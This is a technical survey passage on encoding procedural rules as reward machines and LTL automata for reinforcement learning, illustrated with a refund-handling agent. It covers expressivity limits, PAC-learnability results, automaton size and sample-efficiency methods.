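Suppose the agent must read an order to answer a customer's question. It earns 1 for answering and loses 5 when it enters the state "violated". Ignoring discounting, reading the order is worth 1 after authentication and 1 − 5 = −4 before it. Without u in its state, the agent has a single estimate for both cases, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 if 90% of its reads came after authentication. It must also choose the same action in both cases. It can read straight away, which sometimes breaks the rule, or always ask for a login, which annoys customers who have already logged in. With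 u in its state, the agent can ask only the customers who haven't logged in.

The next section covers whether the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the rule. A later section covers methods that use the machine's structure to learn from fewer samples.

### What a finite machine can and cannot remember

A reward machine can distinguish exactly the histories that regular expressions can. This covers every LTLf rule and some that LTLf cannot express, such as the rule requiring an audit at every tenth step. For that rule, the machine needs a cycle of ten states to count the steps and one more state for violations.

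No reward machine can count without limit. Suppose a machine with n states could check the previous section's rule that a session must contain exactly as many log entries as refunds. Among n + 1 sessions that begin with 0, 1, 2, …, n refunds, at least two, with i and j refunds, must leave the machine in the same state. If i log entries are then added to both, only the first session satisfies the rule, but the machine gives the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

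Capping the number of refunds removes the problem, because the machine then has only finitely many counts to track. Without a cap, the count must be stored outside the machine, for example in a database whose contents are part of the environment's state. Spending limits raise the same problem, which a later section addresses by adding the remaining budget to the state.

### Noisy rewards and random transitions

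An ordinary reward machine outputs a fixed number, but the reward for a completed task may vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and carry it to a market where prices fluctuate. In a stochastic reward machine, each transition outputs a probability distribution from which the learner receives a sample. For the refund agent, the noisy reward could be a customer's satisfaction rating. Q-learning on the product still finds an optimal policy, because the distribution depends only on the current transition of the product. Optimal policies depend only on expected rewards, so two machines with the same expected reward at every step have the same optimal policies.

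In a probabilistic reward machine, the machine's next state is random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with an access card that may need several swipes. The paper's learner is not given the probabilities in advance, but it observes the machine's state at every step.

### Runs that never end

Some agents, such as one that monitors a payment system for months, have no sessions, so there is no final state to check. For these agents, the construction uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if the run takes certain transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often. For the logging rule, these are the transitions that end in "clear".

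A deterministic automaton has only one possible next state for each input. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL rules, such as F G ¬retry, "stop retrying at some point", because no finite prefix of a trace shows that the last retry has happened. At each step, a nondeterministic automaton can either stay where it is or move to a state in which any further retry is a violation. It accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices meets the acceptance condition.

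In a product MDP, however, the policy must make each of the automaton's choices before the rest of the trace exists. For example, an automaton might have to choose between two branches before a fair coin toss, where one branch accepts only heads and the other only tails. The automaton accepts every trace, since one of the branches always works. But a policy that picks the branch in advance succeeds only half the time, so the product gives a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 1.

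Deterministic Rabin automata avoid such choices and can express every LTL rule. They use a list of pairs, each with a good and a bad set of transitions. A run passes if, for at least one pair, it takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows why basing the reward on one pair fails. Its example is a robot on a grid of four cells that must settle in either of two good cells and avoid a forbidden one. The robot's first move always takes it to a good cell, so it is certain to succeed if it then stays there. But each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair. If the reward comes from only one pair, the robot gets more reward by leaving the other good cell and trying again, at the risk of entering the forbidden cell. When each move is equally likely to go either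 way, this policy succeeds only two times in three.

Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These have an initial part with no accepting transitions and a second part that is deterministic, and a run can jump from the first to the second but not back. Implementations such as Shao's make the jump an extra action for the agent that changes only the automaton's state. Under the retry rule, the agent can wait to jump until it reaches a situation where it will never have to retry again.

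It is not enough for the automaton to make one choice and be deterministic afterwards, because the coin-toss automaton does that too. The automaton must also be what Kazemi and colleagues call "good for MDPs", which means that in every MDP, the highest achievable probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule. Known translations produce such an automaton for every LTL rule.

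The remaining task is to define the reward. Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition can favour a policy that takes these transitions more often over one that is more likely to satisfy the rule. Suppose one policy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps, while another takes one at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. The first satisfies the rule with certainty and the second only half the time, but the first averages a reward of 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5.

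Hahn and colleagues solve this by adding an absorbing end state to the product. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the end state with probability 1, however far apart they are, so the two policies now score 1 and 0.5. A run with only k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 5 and ζ = 0.99, this probability is about 5%, and for any fixed k it shrinks towards zero as ζ approaches 1.

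The choice of ζ matters in practice. In one test, a 41-state model offered two paths. The first had accepting transitions early on but ended in a loop without any, while the second had none until its final loop. With ζ near 0, Q-learning assigned both paths the same value. It reliably chose the second path, which was the correct one, only when ζ was close to 1.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a scheme by Bozkurt and co-workers that gets a similar effect from two discount factors. The scheme gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ each time the automaton enters an accepting state, and discounts later rewards by γ₁ at those steps and by γ₂ at all others. As γ₂ approaches 1, the total discounted reward for infinitely many visits approaches (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1.

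### What the policy needs at deployment

The rewards are used only in training, but the trained policy π(a | s, u) still needs the automaton's state u to choose its actions. If the labelling function is available and exact, a short program can update u after each step. This is easy for the refund agent because the record of tool calls shows every login, refund and log entry.

Scoring each step is harder when the labels are uncertain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that the task is then equivalent to a partially observable MDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u). In their example, a robot must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. At one cell that contains pyrite, it estimates a 60% chance of gold.

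A simple tracker rounds 60% up to "gold" and advances the machine's state, and the error carries over into every later step. Tracking a probability can also go wrong. If the robot digs in the same cell three times and treats each dig as independent evidence, it becomes 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% sure that it has gold, although it has learned nothing new. A program that judges from chat messages whether a customer has consented could make the same mistake by reading one ambiguous message three times. Of the three methods Li, Chen and colleagues compare, only a model that predicts u directly from the whole history stays consistent when part of the environment is hidden.

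An explicit machine can help even when the labels are noisy. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) learned the machine from such labels. Their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to encode the history.

### When the context already holds the history

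A language model usually has the conversation and its tool calls in its context. The automaton's state is a function of that history, so the model has the information it needs to work out the state, though how reliably it can do so depends on the rule.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems into four classes of increasing difficulty, which it illustrates with variables in a program. Rules for the refund agent fit into the same classes:

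| Class | Change to a variable | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set once and never changed | Authenticate before reading; at most two refunds |
| Aperiodic | Replaced by a new value | Log every refund eventually |
| Soluble | Updated from its own old value | Audit at every tenth step |
| General | Swapped with another variable | Track five parcels whose addresses the customer keeps swapping |

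The refund cap belongs to the easiest class because its automaton never returns to a state it has left. The logging rule is harder because its automaton can switch between "clear" and "pending" any number of times. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two classes. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as sequences grew longer and was close to zero on the hardest problems. Many procedural rules therefore need only the kinds of tracking that current models do well. But the benchmark uses artificial sequences, and in a real conversation the model must also recognise the relevant events.

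Models may not keep a running state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined the internal activity of three older open models as they read about objects moving between boxes. It found that the models gathered the relevant facts when they reached a query about a particular box, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as they read. If a refund agent works the same way, it has to find the login in the transcript again each time the login matters. A developer who shortens long conversations by deleting old turns could delete the only evidence that the customer logged in.

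Writing out the intermediate states helps a language model track state. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model tracked state effectively when they did this. A program outside the model can also do the tracking. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a reward machine's state as external memory, which the agent tracks alongside the environment's state. *ARM-FM* (2025) gives each machine state a plain-language instruction and gives the policy an embedding of that instruction, a list of numbers that represents the text.

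For a language model, the program can put the current state into the prompt as text, for example "Customer authenticated. Two refunds issued, no more allowed. One refund not yet logged." The model then doesn't have to reconstruct the state from the transcript, and the text stays correct even after the developer deletes the turns it summarises.

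## Which rules can no reward express, and which can no learner guarantee?

The policy that earns the most reward from a reward machine may not be the one most likely to satisfy the rule. Even if it is, the learner may be unable to guarantee that it will find that policy within a number of samples fixed in advance. Discounted rewards come with strong learning guarantees but can make the wrong policy optimal. Average rewards can make the right policy optimal for every LTL rule, but no learner can guarantee finding it in every environment within a number of samples fixed in advance.

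### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that under each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal and every other policy is worse.

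One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Swapping the action names in one state gives a rule that the refund shop might want, where the agent must choose the same action in both states. Customers arrive by chat or email, and the agent can pay refunds in cash or vouchers, as long as it treats both groups alike. Suppose a Markov reward makes "always cash" and "always vouchers" both optimal. Then cash and vouchers are equally good for chat customers, and also for email customers. Paying chat customers in cash and email customers in vouchers is therefore optimal too, although it breaks the rule.

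Letting one acceptable policy score slightly lower than the other does not help. If "always vouchers" is not optimal, switching one of the two groups to cash gives a policy that scores at least as well but treats the groups differently. A reward machine avoids the problem by storing the first payment method and penalising any change.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires the environment's transition probabilities as input. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments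 but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Trade-offs, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. If it only had to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem would be easy whenever that policy picks a fixed action in each state. The designer could pay 1 each time the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. But training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also compare imperfect policies correctly. Under this test, three classes of task mostly fail:

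- **Multi-objective tasks** combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. "Maximise customer satisfaction, provided that the expected safety score stays above a threshold" does not, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.
- **Risk-sensitive tasks** may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A natural fix is a second reward whose total grows more slowly as the first total rises. For discount factors of at least 0.5, this is impossible. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one total is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so both lead to the same attitude to risk.
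- **Modal tasks** depend on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In one known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and base an ordinary reward on the list. No ordinary reward expresses the task in all environments.

Memory helps with only some of these rules. An agent that records its total so far can judge whether another gamble is worth taking, but a record of the past doesn't show what the environment would have allowed. Memory also doesn't help with a threshold on an expected score, because the threshold applies to many runs together and a reward scores each run separately. A later section covers methods that enforce such thresholds directly.

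### The petrol station

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an optimality-preserving translation for rules in LTL. Such a translation turns a rule into a reward so that every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the rule. It may use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

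In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) use a small example to show that Markov rewards cannot express every LTL objective. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once, which in LTL is ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol). On the road, the car can either drive on and stay on the road or turn into the station. From the station it returns to the road. The learner maximises the average reward per step over an endless run. Let r be the reward for driving on.

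1. A car that obeys the rule makes one visit and then drives on for ever. The visit takes two steps, and their share of the average shrinks to zero, so the average is r.
2. A car that never visits the station drives on at every step, so its average is also r.
3. If the obedient policy is optimal, the policy that never visits is therefore optimal too, although it always breaks the rule.

Suppose driving on earns 1, entering the station earns 10 and returning earns 0. A car that visits the station once averages 1.008 per step after 1,000 steps and 1.000008 after a million. The bonus also makes things worse, because a car that shuttles in and out of the station averages 5. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help, since nothing in the example is random.

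Discounting the Markov reward does not help, because a discounted Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. On this road, such a policy either never turns in or, with probability 1, turns in repeatedly.

A reward machine with three states solves the problem. The states record whether the car has made no visits, one visit, or more than one, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state. A car that visits exactly once averages 1, and a car that never visits or keeps returning averages 0.

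### Why discounting can favour the wrong policy

A discounted reward can fail to express a rule even when it has memory. Suppose the rule is F resolved, and the refund agent can send a disputed refund to one of two desks. An automatic desk settles 90% of disputes at the next step and never settles the rest. A human desk has a 1% chance of settling the dispute at each step, so it settles every dispute eventually. Under the rule, the human desk is the better choice because its success probability is 1, compared with 0.9 for the automatic desk.

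If the agent earns 1 when the dispute is resolved, the automatic desk is worth 0.9γ and the human desk is worth

0.01γ + 0.01 × 0.99γ² + 0.01 × 0.99²γ³ + … = 0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ).

With γ = 0.99, these come to about 0.89 and 0.50, so the agent chooses the automatic desk. Raising γ to 0.9999 makes the human desk worth 0.99, and the agent correctly chooses it. But if the human desk had only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the dispute at each step, it would be worth about 0.01, and the agent would again choose wrongly.

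Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. In some environments, any discounted reward the designer fixes in advance will, under some transition probabilities, favour a policy that is not optimal for the rule. The proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so a larger reward machine would not help. The same result holds for safety rules.

The schemes by Hahn and co-workers and by Bozkurt and co-workers in the previous section both tune a parameter towards 1. They favour the right policy once the parameter is close enough, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

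Sessions with a fixed maximum length avoid the difficulty. The shop can give a reward of 1 at the end of a session that satisfied the rule and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected reward then equals the probability of satisfying the rule.

### What an average-reward machine has to see

Average reward does not discount later steps. For F resolved, a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the dispute is resolved. A run then averages 1 if the dispute is ever resolved, however long that takes, and 0 if it never is. For a safety rule, the machine gives 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

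Recurrence rules such as G F backup ("keep making backups") are harder. Alur and colleagues prove that no average-reward machine whose only input is labels, such as *backup*, works for this rule in every environment. As the previous section showed, a fixed reward for each backup can favour frequent backups over reliable ones. Giving a reward of 1 for each of the n steps after a backup does not fix this, because a system that never fails but backs up only once every m steps averages n/m, which is close to zero if m is large enough. Every label-only machine has this weakness, because it must give a higher average reward for constant backups than for none, and long gaps between backups pull the average down towards the reward for none.

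Le and colleagues nevertheless prove that an optimality-preserving translation to average-reward machines exists for every LTL rule, a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The two results are compatible because the new machine also sees the environment's states and the agent's actions, and the designer builds it for a particular set of states and labels. It works as follows:

1. The machine tracks the state of the rule's automaton and every transition seen so far.
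2. From these, it identifies regions in which the agent could stay for ever and satisfy the rule, and it selects one action for each state in them.
3. It pays 1 per step while the agent is in such a region and takes the selected actions.
4. If the agent deviates, the machine pays nothing until the agent discovers a new transition.

Once the agent settles into a repeating cycle that includes a backup, this machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the average reward is 1 even if the cycle takes a million steps.

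The drawback is that the machine can be very large, because it needs a separate state for each set of transitions that may have occurred so far. With 20 possible transitions, there can be about a million such sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the rule's automaton.

### Two environments that look the same

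Even with a correct reward, the learner must still find the best policy. A learner has a PAC guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the rule, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues use two environments to show why this is often impossible. Each has a start state g, a good state h and a bad state q, and the rule is F h. In the first environment, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. The agent can't leave h or q in either environment. An agent that knew which environment it was in would repeat the right action and reach h with probability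 1.

Until the learner sees a transition out of g, its data look the same in both environments. The chance of seeing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.000001 and N = 10,000, this bound is about 1%, so at least 99% of the time the learner has to guess.

The guess leads to a lower bound on N. Whichever action finally takes the agent out of g is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. A policy therefore can't be within ε of optimal in both if ε is below 1/2. It follows that in at least one of the environments, a learner that has seen no exit fails at least half the time. Its overall failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N / 2, and keeping this below δ requires

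N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the numbers are:

| p | Greatest chance of seeing an exit in 10,000 samples | Minimum samples for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | about 1,600 |
| 0.0001 | 63% | about 16,100 |
| 0.00001 | 9.5% | about 161,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0% | about 1.6 million |

Every row has the same numbers of states and actions and the same ε and δ. A PAC guarantee would need one value of N that works for every row and for smaller values of p as well, but no such value exists.

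The same pair of environments rules out a guarantee for the safety rule G ¬q. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to show that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee across all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. Every other formula has a trace whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For example, a trace with no leaks satisfies G ¬leak, but a leak could occur at any later step. Similarly, a trace with no log entries violates F log, but an entry could still appear. To prove the result, Yang and colleagues build a pair of environments around such a trace, with a rare transition that decides the outcome.

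They also ran existing algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the probability of learning a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. Someone who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples how close that probability is to 1.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety rules have no PAC guarantee, and their proof shows how discounted rewards differ. Suppose one action has no risk of a violation, while another has a one-in-a-million risk at each step. The estimated risks may be almost identical, but over an endless run, always taking the first action satisfies the rule with probability 1, and always taking the second does so with probability 0. Under a discounted reward, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause only small errors in a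 policy's value. Discounting makes learning reliable because it gives little weight to distant events, but for the same reason it can favour the wrong policy.

### Bounded horizons

The simplest way to recover a guarantee is to limit the length of a run. With the earlier 200-step session limit, the positive half of the theorem applies to all the shop's rules. In the pair of environments above with p = 0.000001, any policy has at most about a 0.02% chance of reaching h within 200 steps. A wrong guess therefore lowers that chance by at most about 0.02 percentage points, which is negligible for any reasonable ε.

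Limiting a rule to a fixed number of steps assumes that later events do not matter. That assumption suits a customer-service session better than a payment monitor that runs for months, which could satisfy a 200-step rule and still fail at step 201.

### Knowing something about the environment

A learner can also have a guarantee for unlimited runs if it knows enough about the environment. Yang and colleagues point to one algorithm that requires a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability, and another that requires a bound on the mixing time, roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. A learner cannot get the first bound from data alone. If an event has not occurred in 10,000 samples, it is probably rare or impossible, but the samples are not enough to tell whether its probability is zero or one in a million.

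Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, work out how much data such knowledge makes sufficient. Their learner can sample any action in any state, as with a simulator that can start anywhere. Two quantities matter:

- B bounds the expected time before the system enters the states that it will keep revisiting.
- p is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside regions where the agent can stay for ever.

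Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a learner needs B/ε² samples per state and action for reachability rules such as F resolved, and 1/p + B/ε² for recurrence rules such as G F backup. With B = 50, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, that is 5,000 samples for reachability and 6,000 for recurrence. If p falls to 0.000001, the recurrence figure rises to about a million. Both rates are close to the best possible. They also apply to rules with a constraint, such as maximising the chance of servicing some locations for ever while keeping a minimum chance of always returning to a charging station.

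The extra term comes from loops that the agent may or may not be able to repeat. For example, an agent might have to choose between two storage systems. The first has a 50% chance of making backups forever and otherwise makes none. The second makes one backup and then goes down, with a probability β of recovering at each later step. If β is positive, however small, the second system makes infinitely many backups and satisfies the rule with probability 1, but if β is zero, it never makes another. The learner must therefore distinguish zero from a tiny β, which takes about 1/p samples if p is the smallest positive value that β could have. Knowing B does not help, because the system can enter this loop at once and still take a very long time to go round it.

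For reachability, a bound on B is enough because it excludes the hard cases. In the pair of environments above, the agent waits 1/p steps in g on average, so B = 50 rules out any p below 0.02.

### Giving later events less weight

Another approach is to change what the formula means. Yang and colleagues describe one such alternative, geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator applies for a random number of steps. Suppose F log continues to apply from one step to the next with probability 0.99. A log entry after ten steps then counts for 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and one after 300 steps counts for about 0.05. With the same probability, a leak after 300 steps reduces the score of G ¬leak by only about 0.05. The learner receives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and a policy that reliably leaks late may score well.

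The 2023 paper *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* proves that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. A discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 qualifies, because rewards after the first H steps can change it by at most γ^H / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, H is 917. The ordinary meaning of F log does not qualify, because two runs can agree for any number of steps without writing the entry, after which one writes it and the other never does.

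If the score can only be 0 or 1, uniform continuity means that the verdict must be settled within a fixed number of steps, so the rule must be finitary. Uniform continuity therefore widens the guarantee only for graded scores. That guarantee covers the graded score, and maximising the score may not maximise the probability of satisfying the original rule, as the example of the two desks shows.

### Guarantees only in the limit

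A learner can keep the original rule and still be certain to find an optimal policy eventually, but without knowing when this will happen. Le and colleagues prove this for every LTL rule. Their algorithm translates the rule into an average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the target accuracy is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². In late enough rounds, any policy that meets the target accuracy for the discounted problem is also optimal for the average reward. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

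Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* without converting the rule into a reward. Their algorithm starts by guessing that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then halves the guess, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability at each stage. Once the guess is low enough, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Only finitely many policies choose a fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any such policy within the tolerance of the best must be optimal.

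The newer paper describes the 2024 result as showing only that the policies' values converge, but Theorem 16 of the 2024 paper also states that all policies are optimal from some round onwards. The newer analysis adds an explicit link between the stage at which the policies become optimal and properties of the environment. However, its worst-case bound is extremely loose. For five states, two actions and transition probabilities in tenths, it guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁹, which the tolerance would not reach until stage 97.

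On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies' success rates settled at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, in which several processes compete for shared resources, the algorithm found a good policy long before it could certify one, because its upper and lower bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. Not all the benchmarks are demanding, however. In one, the best achievable success probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

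### How far the theorems reach in practice

The negative results rule out a guarantee that covers every environment, but they do not imply that a learner will fail in a particular one. The hard cases all depend on rare transitions that decide the outcome. The refund agent's authentication rule has no such transitions, because a successful call to the order-reading tool always makes *read* true. The difficulty would return if, for example, the payment system occasionally confirmed a refund without sending the money.

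Developers can also estimate a finished policy's violation rate from sample sessions, even if the learning method came with no guarantee. The estimate applies only to sessions like those sampled, and it does not show that the policy is close to optimal.

For language models, even the positive results are of little practical use. The number of samples in a PAC guarantee grows with the number of states, and a language model's state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The 200-step limit makes the shop's rules learnable in principle, but the theorem guarantees success only after more training sessions than the shop could run.

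## What does a more expressive rule cost in computation and data?

A rule may take too much computation or data to learn in practice, even if a learner can be guaranteed to learn it. The automaton for the rule can be very large, and it multiplies the number of situations the learner has to master. The reward can also be so rare that the learner has almost nothing to learn from.

### How large the automaton gets

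Suppose an agent must reach ten goals in any order, F g₁ ∧ F g₂ ∧ … ∧ F g₁₀. The automaton has to record which goals the agent has reached, so it needs a separate state for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of goals. Two different subsets can't share a state because some goal is in only one of them. If the agent then reaches all the other goals, it has satisfied the rule only if it had already reached that one.

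If the order is fixed, the automaton needs only 11 states, because it only has to record how many goals the agent has reached, from zero to ten. The two formulas are similar in length, so a rule's length is a poor guide to the computation and data it needs. Fixing the order keeps the automaton small, but it permits only one of 3,628,800 possible orders, so the agent may have to take a much longer route.

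In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. For example, suppose each step of a returns session describes one item by n yes/no facts, such as whether it is faulty or unopened, and the last description must match an earlier one. The formula needs one clause per fact, but n facts allow 2ⁿ different descriptions, and the automaton has to record which of them have appeared. With three facts there are 256 possible records, and with five there are about 4.3 billion. Most practical rules need far fewer states. The shop's three refund rules together need at most 24.

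### More states and less feedback

Q-learning keeps 400 estimates on a grid of 100 cells with four actions. It keeps 4,400 in the product of the grid and the fixed-order automaton, and 409,600 in the product with the any-order automaton. A neural network can generalise across these cases instead of storing each one, but it must still be trained on enough of them.

Rewards also become rarer. Suppose the agent earns a reward only for reaching all ten goals in order. If an untrained agent has a 20% chance of reaching each successive goal before the episode ends, it succeeds in about one episode in ten million (0.2¹⁰), and every episode before that earns zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated running robot that earned its main reward for completing a lap between two points. A standard deep learning algorithm trained on the product was still no better than random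 after 30 million steps, which took over three days.

### Restricting the rules

One remedy is to allow only safety rules and guarantee (also called co-safe) rules. An ordinary finite automaton is then enough, and an episode can stop as soon as the verdict is known, but the developer can no longer express recurring duties such as "keep making backups". The automaton can still be large, since the ten-goal rule is co-safe and needs 1,024 states.

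Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule, but it can make the automaton larger. The rule "log every refund eventually" needs two states, while "log every refund within 200 steps" needs 202, because the automaton has to count the steps since the oldest unlogged refund.

### Learning from one step in every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by reusing each step. Suppose the refund agent reads an order before authenticating the customer. The reward machine can calculate what the same action would have earned in each of its other states, so the learner also gets an example of reading an order after authentication. The procedure, called counterfactual experience, works as follows:

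1. The agent takes action a in environment state s and reaches s′.
2. For every machine state ū, the program computes the next machine state and the reward that this transition would have produced.
3. The learner updates its estimates with all of these examples, not only the one that occurred.

The method still converges to an optimal policy with tabular Q-learning. It outperformed learning on the plain product in all of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, and the running robot learned to complete about nine laps per episode.

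The learner makes one update per machine state at every step, so computation grows with the number of states. The any-order rule would need 1,024 updates per step instead of one. In one deep learning experiment, the researchers scaled both the stored experience and the training batches with the number of machine states. At 1,024 states, their basic store of 50,000 examples would grow to about 51 million.

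The method also requires an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, and it assumes that the environment would respond the same way in every machine state. That assumption is awkward for a language model that reads the whole transcript, because an invented example could combine the state "authenticated" with a transcript that contains no login.

Reusing experience doesn't help if none of the invented examples earns a reward either. In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of points and earned its main reward only at the last one. With counterfactual experience, it only sometimes solved this task.

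### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. The danger is that the agent learns to collect them instead of finishing the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adding

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

to the reward for moving from u to u′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends and leave γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀). If every terminal state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(u₀) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same.

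Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically by solving the reward machine as if it were a small environment. In the earlier coffee task, with γ = 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.09 per step before it has coffee and 0.1 per step afterwards. Breaking a decoration before fetching coffee ends the episode and gives the agent 0.9. An agent that wanders forever without coffee collects the same discounted total, 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + … = 0.9. The two failures are therefore worth the same, and only a delivery brings a higher total.

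Shaping sped up ordinary Q-learning and counterfactual experience on grids, but it did not help in the environments with continuous states or actions. The shaping potentials depend only on the machine's state, so the agent gets 0.09 per step whether it is walking towards the coffee or away from it.

### Splitting a rule into subgoals

The ten-goal task needs only ten basic skills, one for reaching each goal. A planner can then choose the order, so the learner doesn't have to master 1,024 versions of the environment.

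The weakness is that each skill is trained without regard to what comes next. In the coffee task, the skill for fetching coffee takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine even when another one lies on a shorter route to the office. The running robot showed the same problem when Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a separate skill for each move between machine states. It ran at full speed to each end of the track, overshot, and completed about six laps instead of nine. This method performed best on the chain of points, where the robot never had to turn round.

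Constraints also reduce the savings, because "reach B" and "reach B while avoiding C" may need different skills. Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, train two policies per goal, a direct one and a cautious one that avoids all other labelled regions. Their system follows the direct policy and switches to the cautious one when the next step would break the rule. On one grid task, the combined policy took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the cautious policy and 25 for the shortest solution. The method can handle new combinations of goals without retraining, but its planner assumes that each action has a predictable outcome and that the environment never changes. It can also miss a constraint if the region to avoid touches the region to reach.

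### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, keep the goals and the safety constraints separate throughout learning, and allow both to change as the task progresses. Their algorithm, ACQL, first translates the rule into a deterministic Büchi automaton. For each automaton state, it then extracts two things:

- **The current constraint.** ACQL finds the transitions that lead to states from which the rule can no longer be satisfied, and forbids the conditions that trigger them.
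- **The current subgoals.** These come from the remaining transitions out of the state.

Before authentication, the rule ¬read U auth imposes a constraint, not to read an order, and a subgoal, to authenticate. After authentication, it imposes no constraint.

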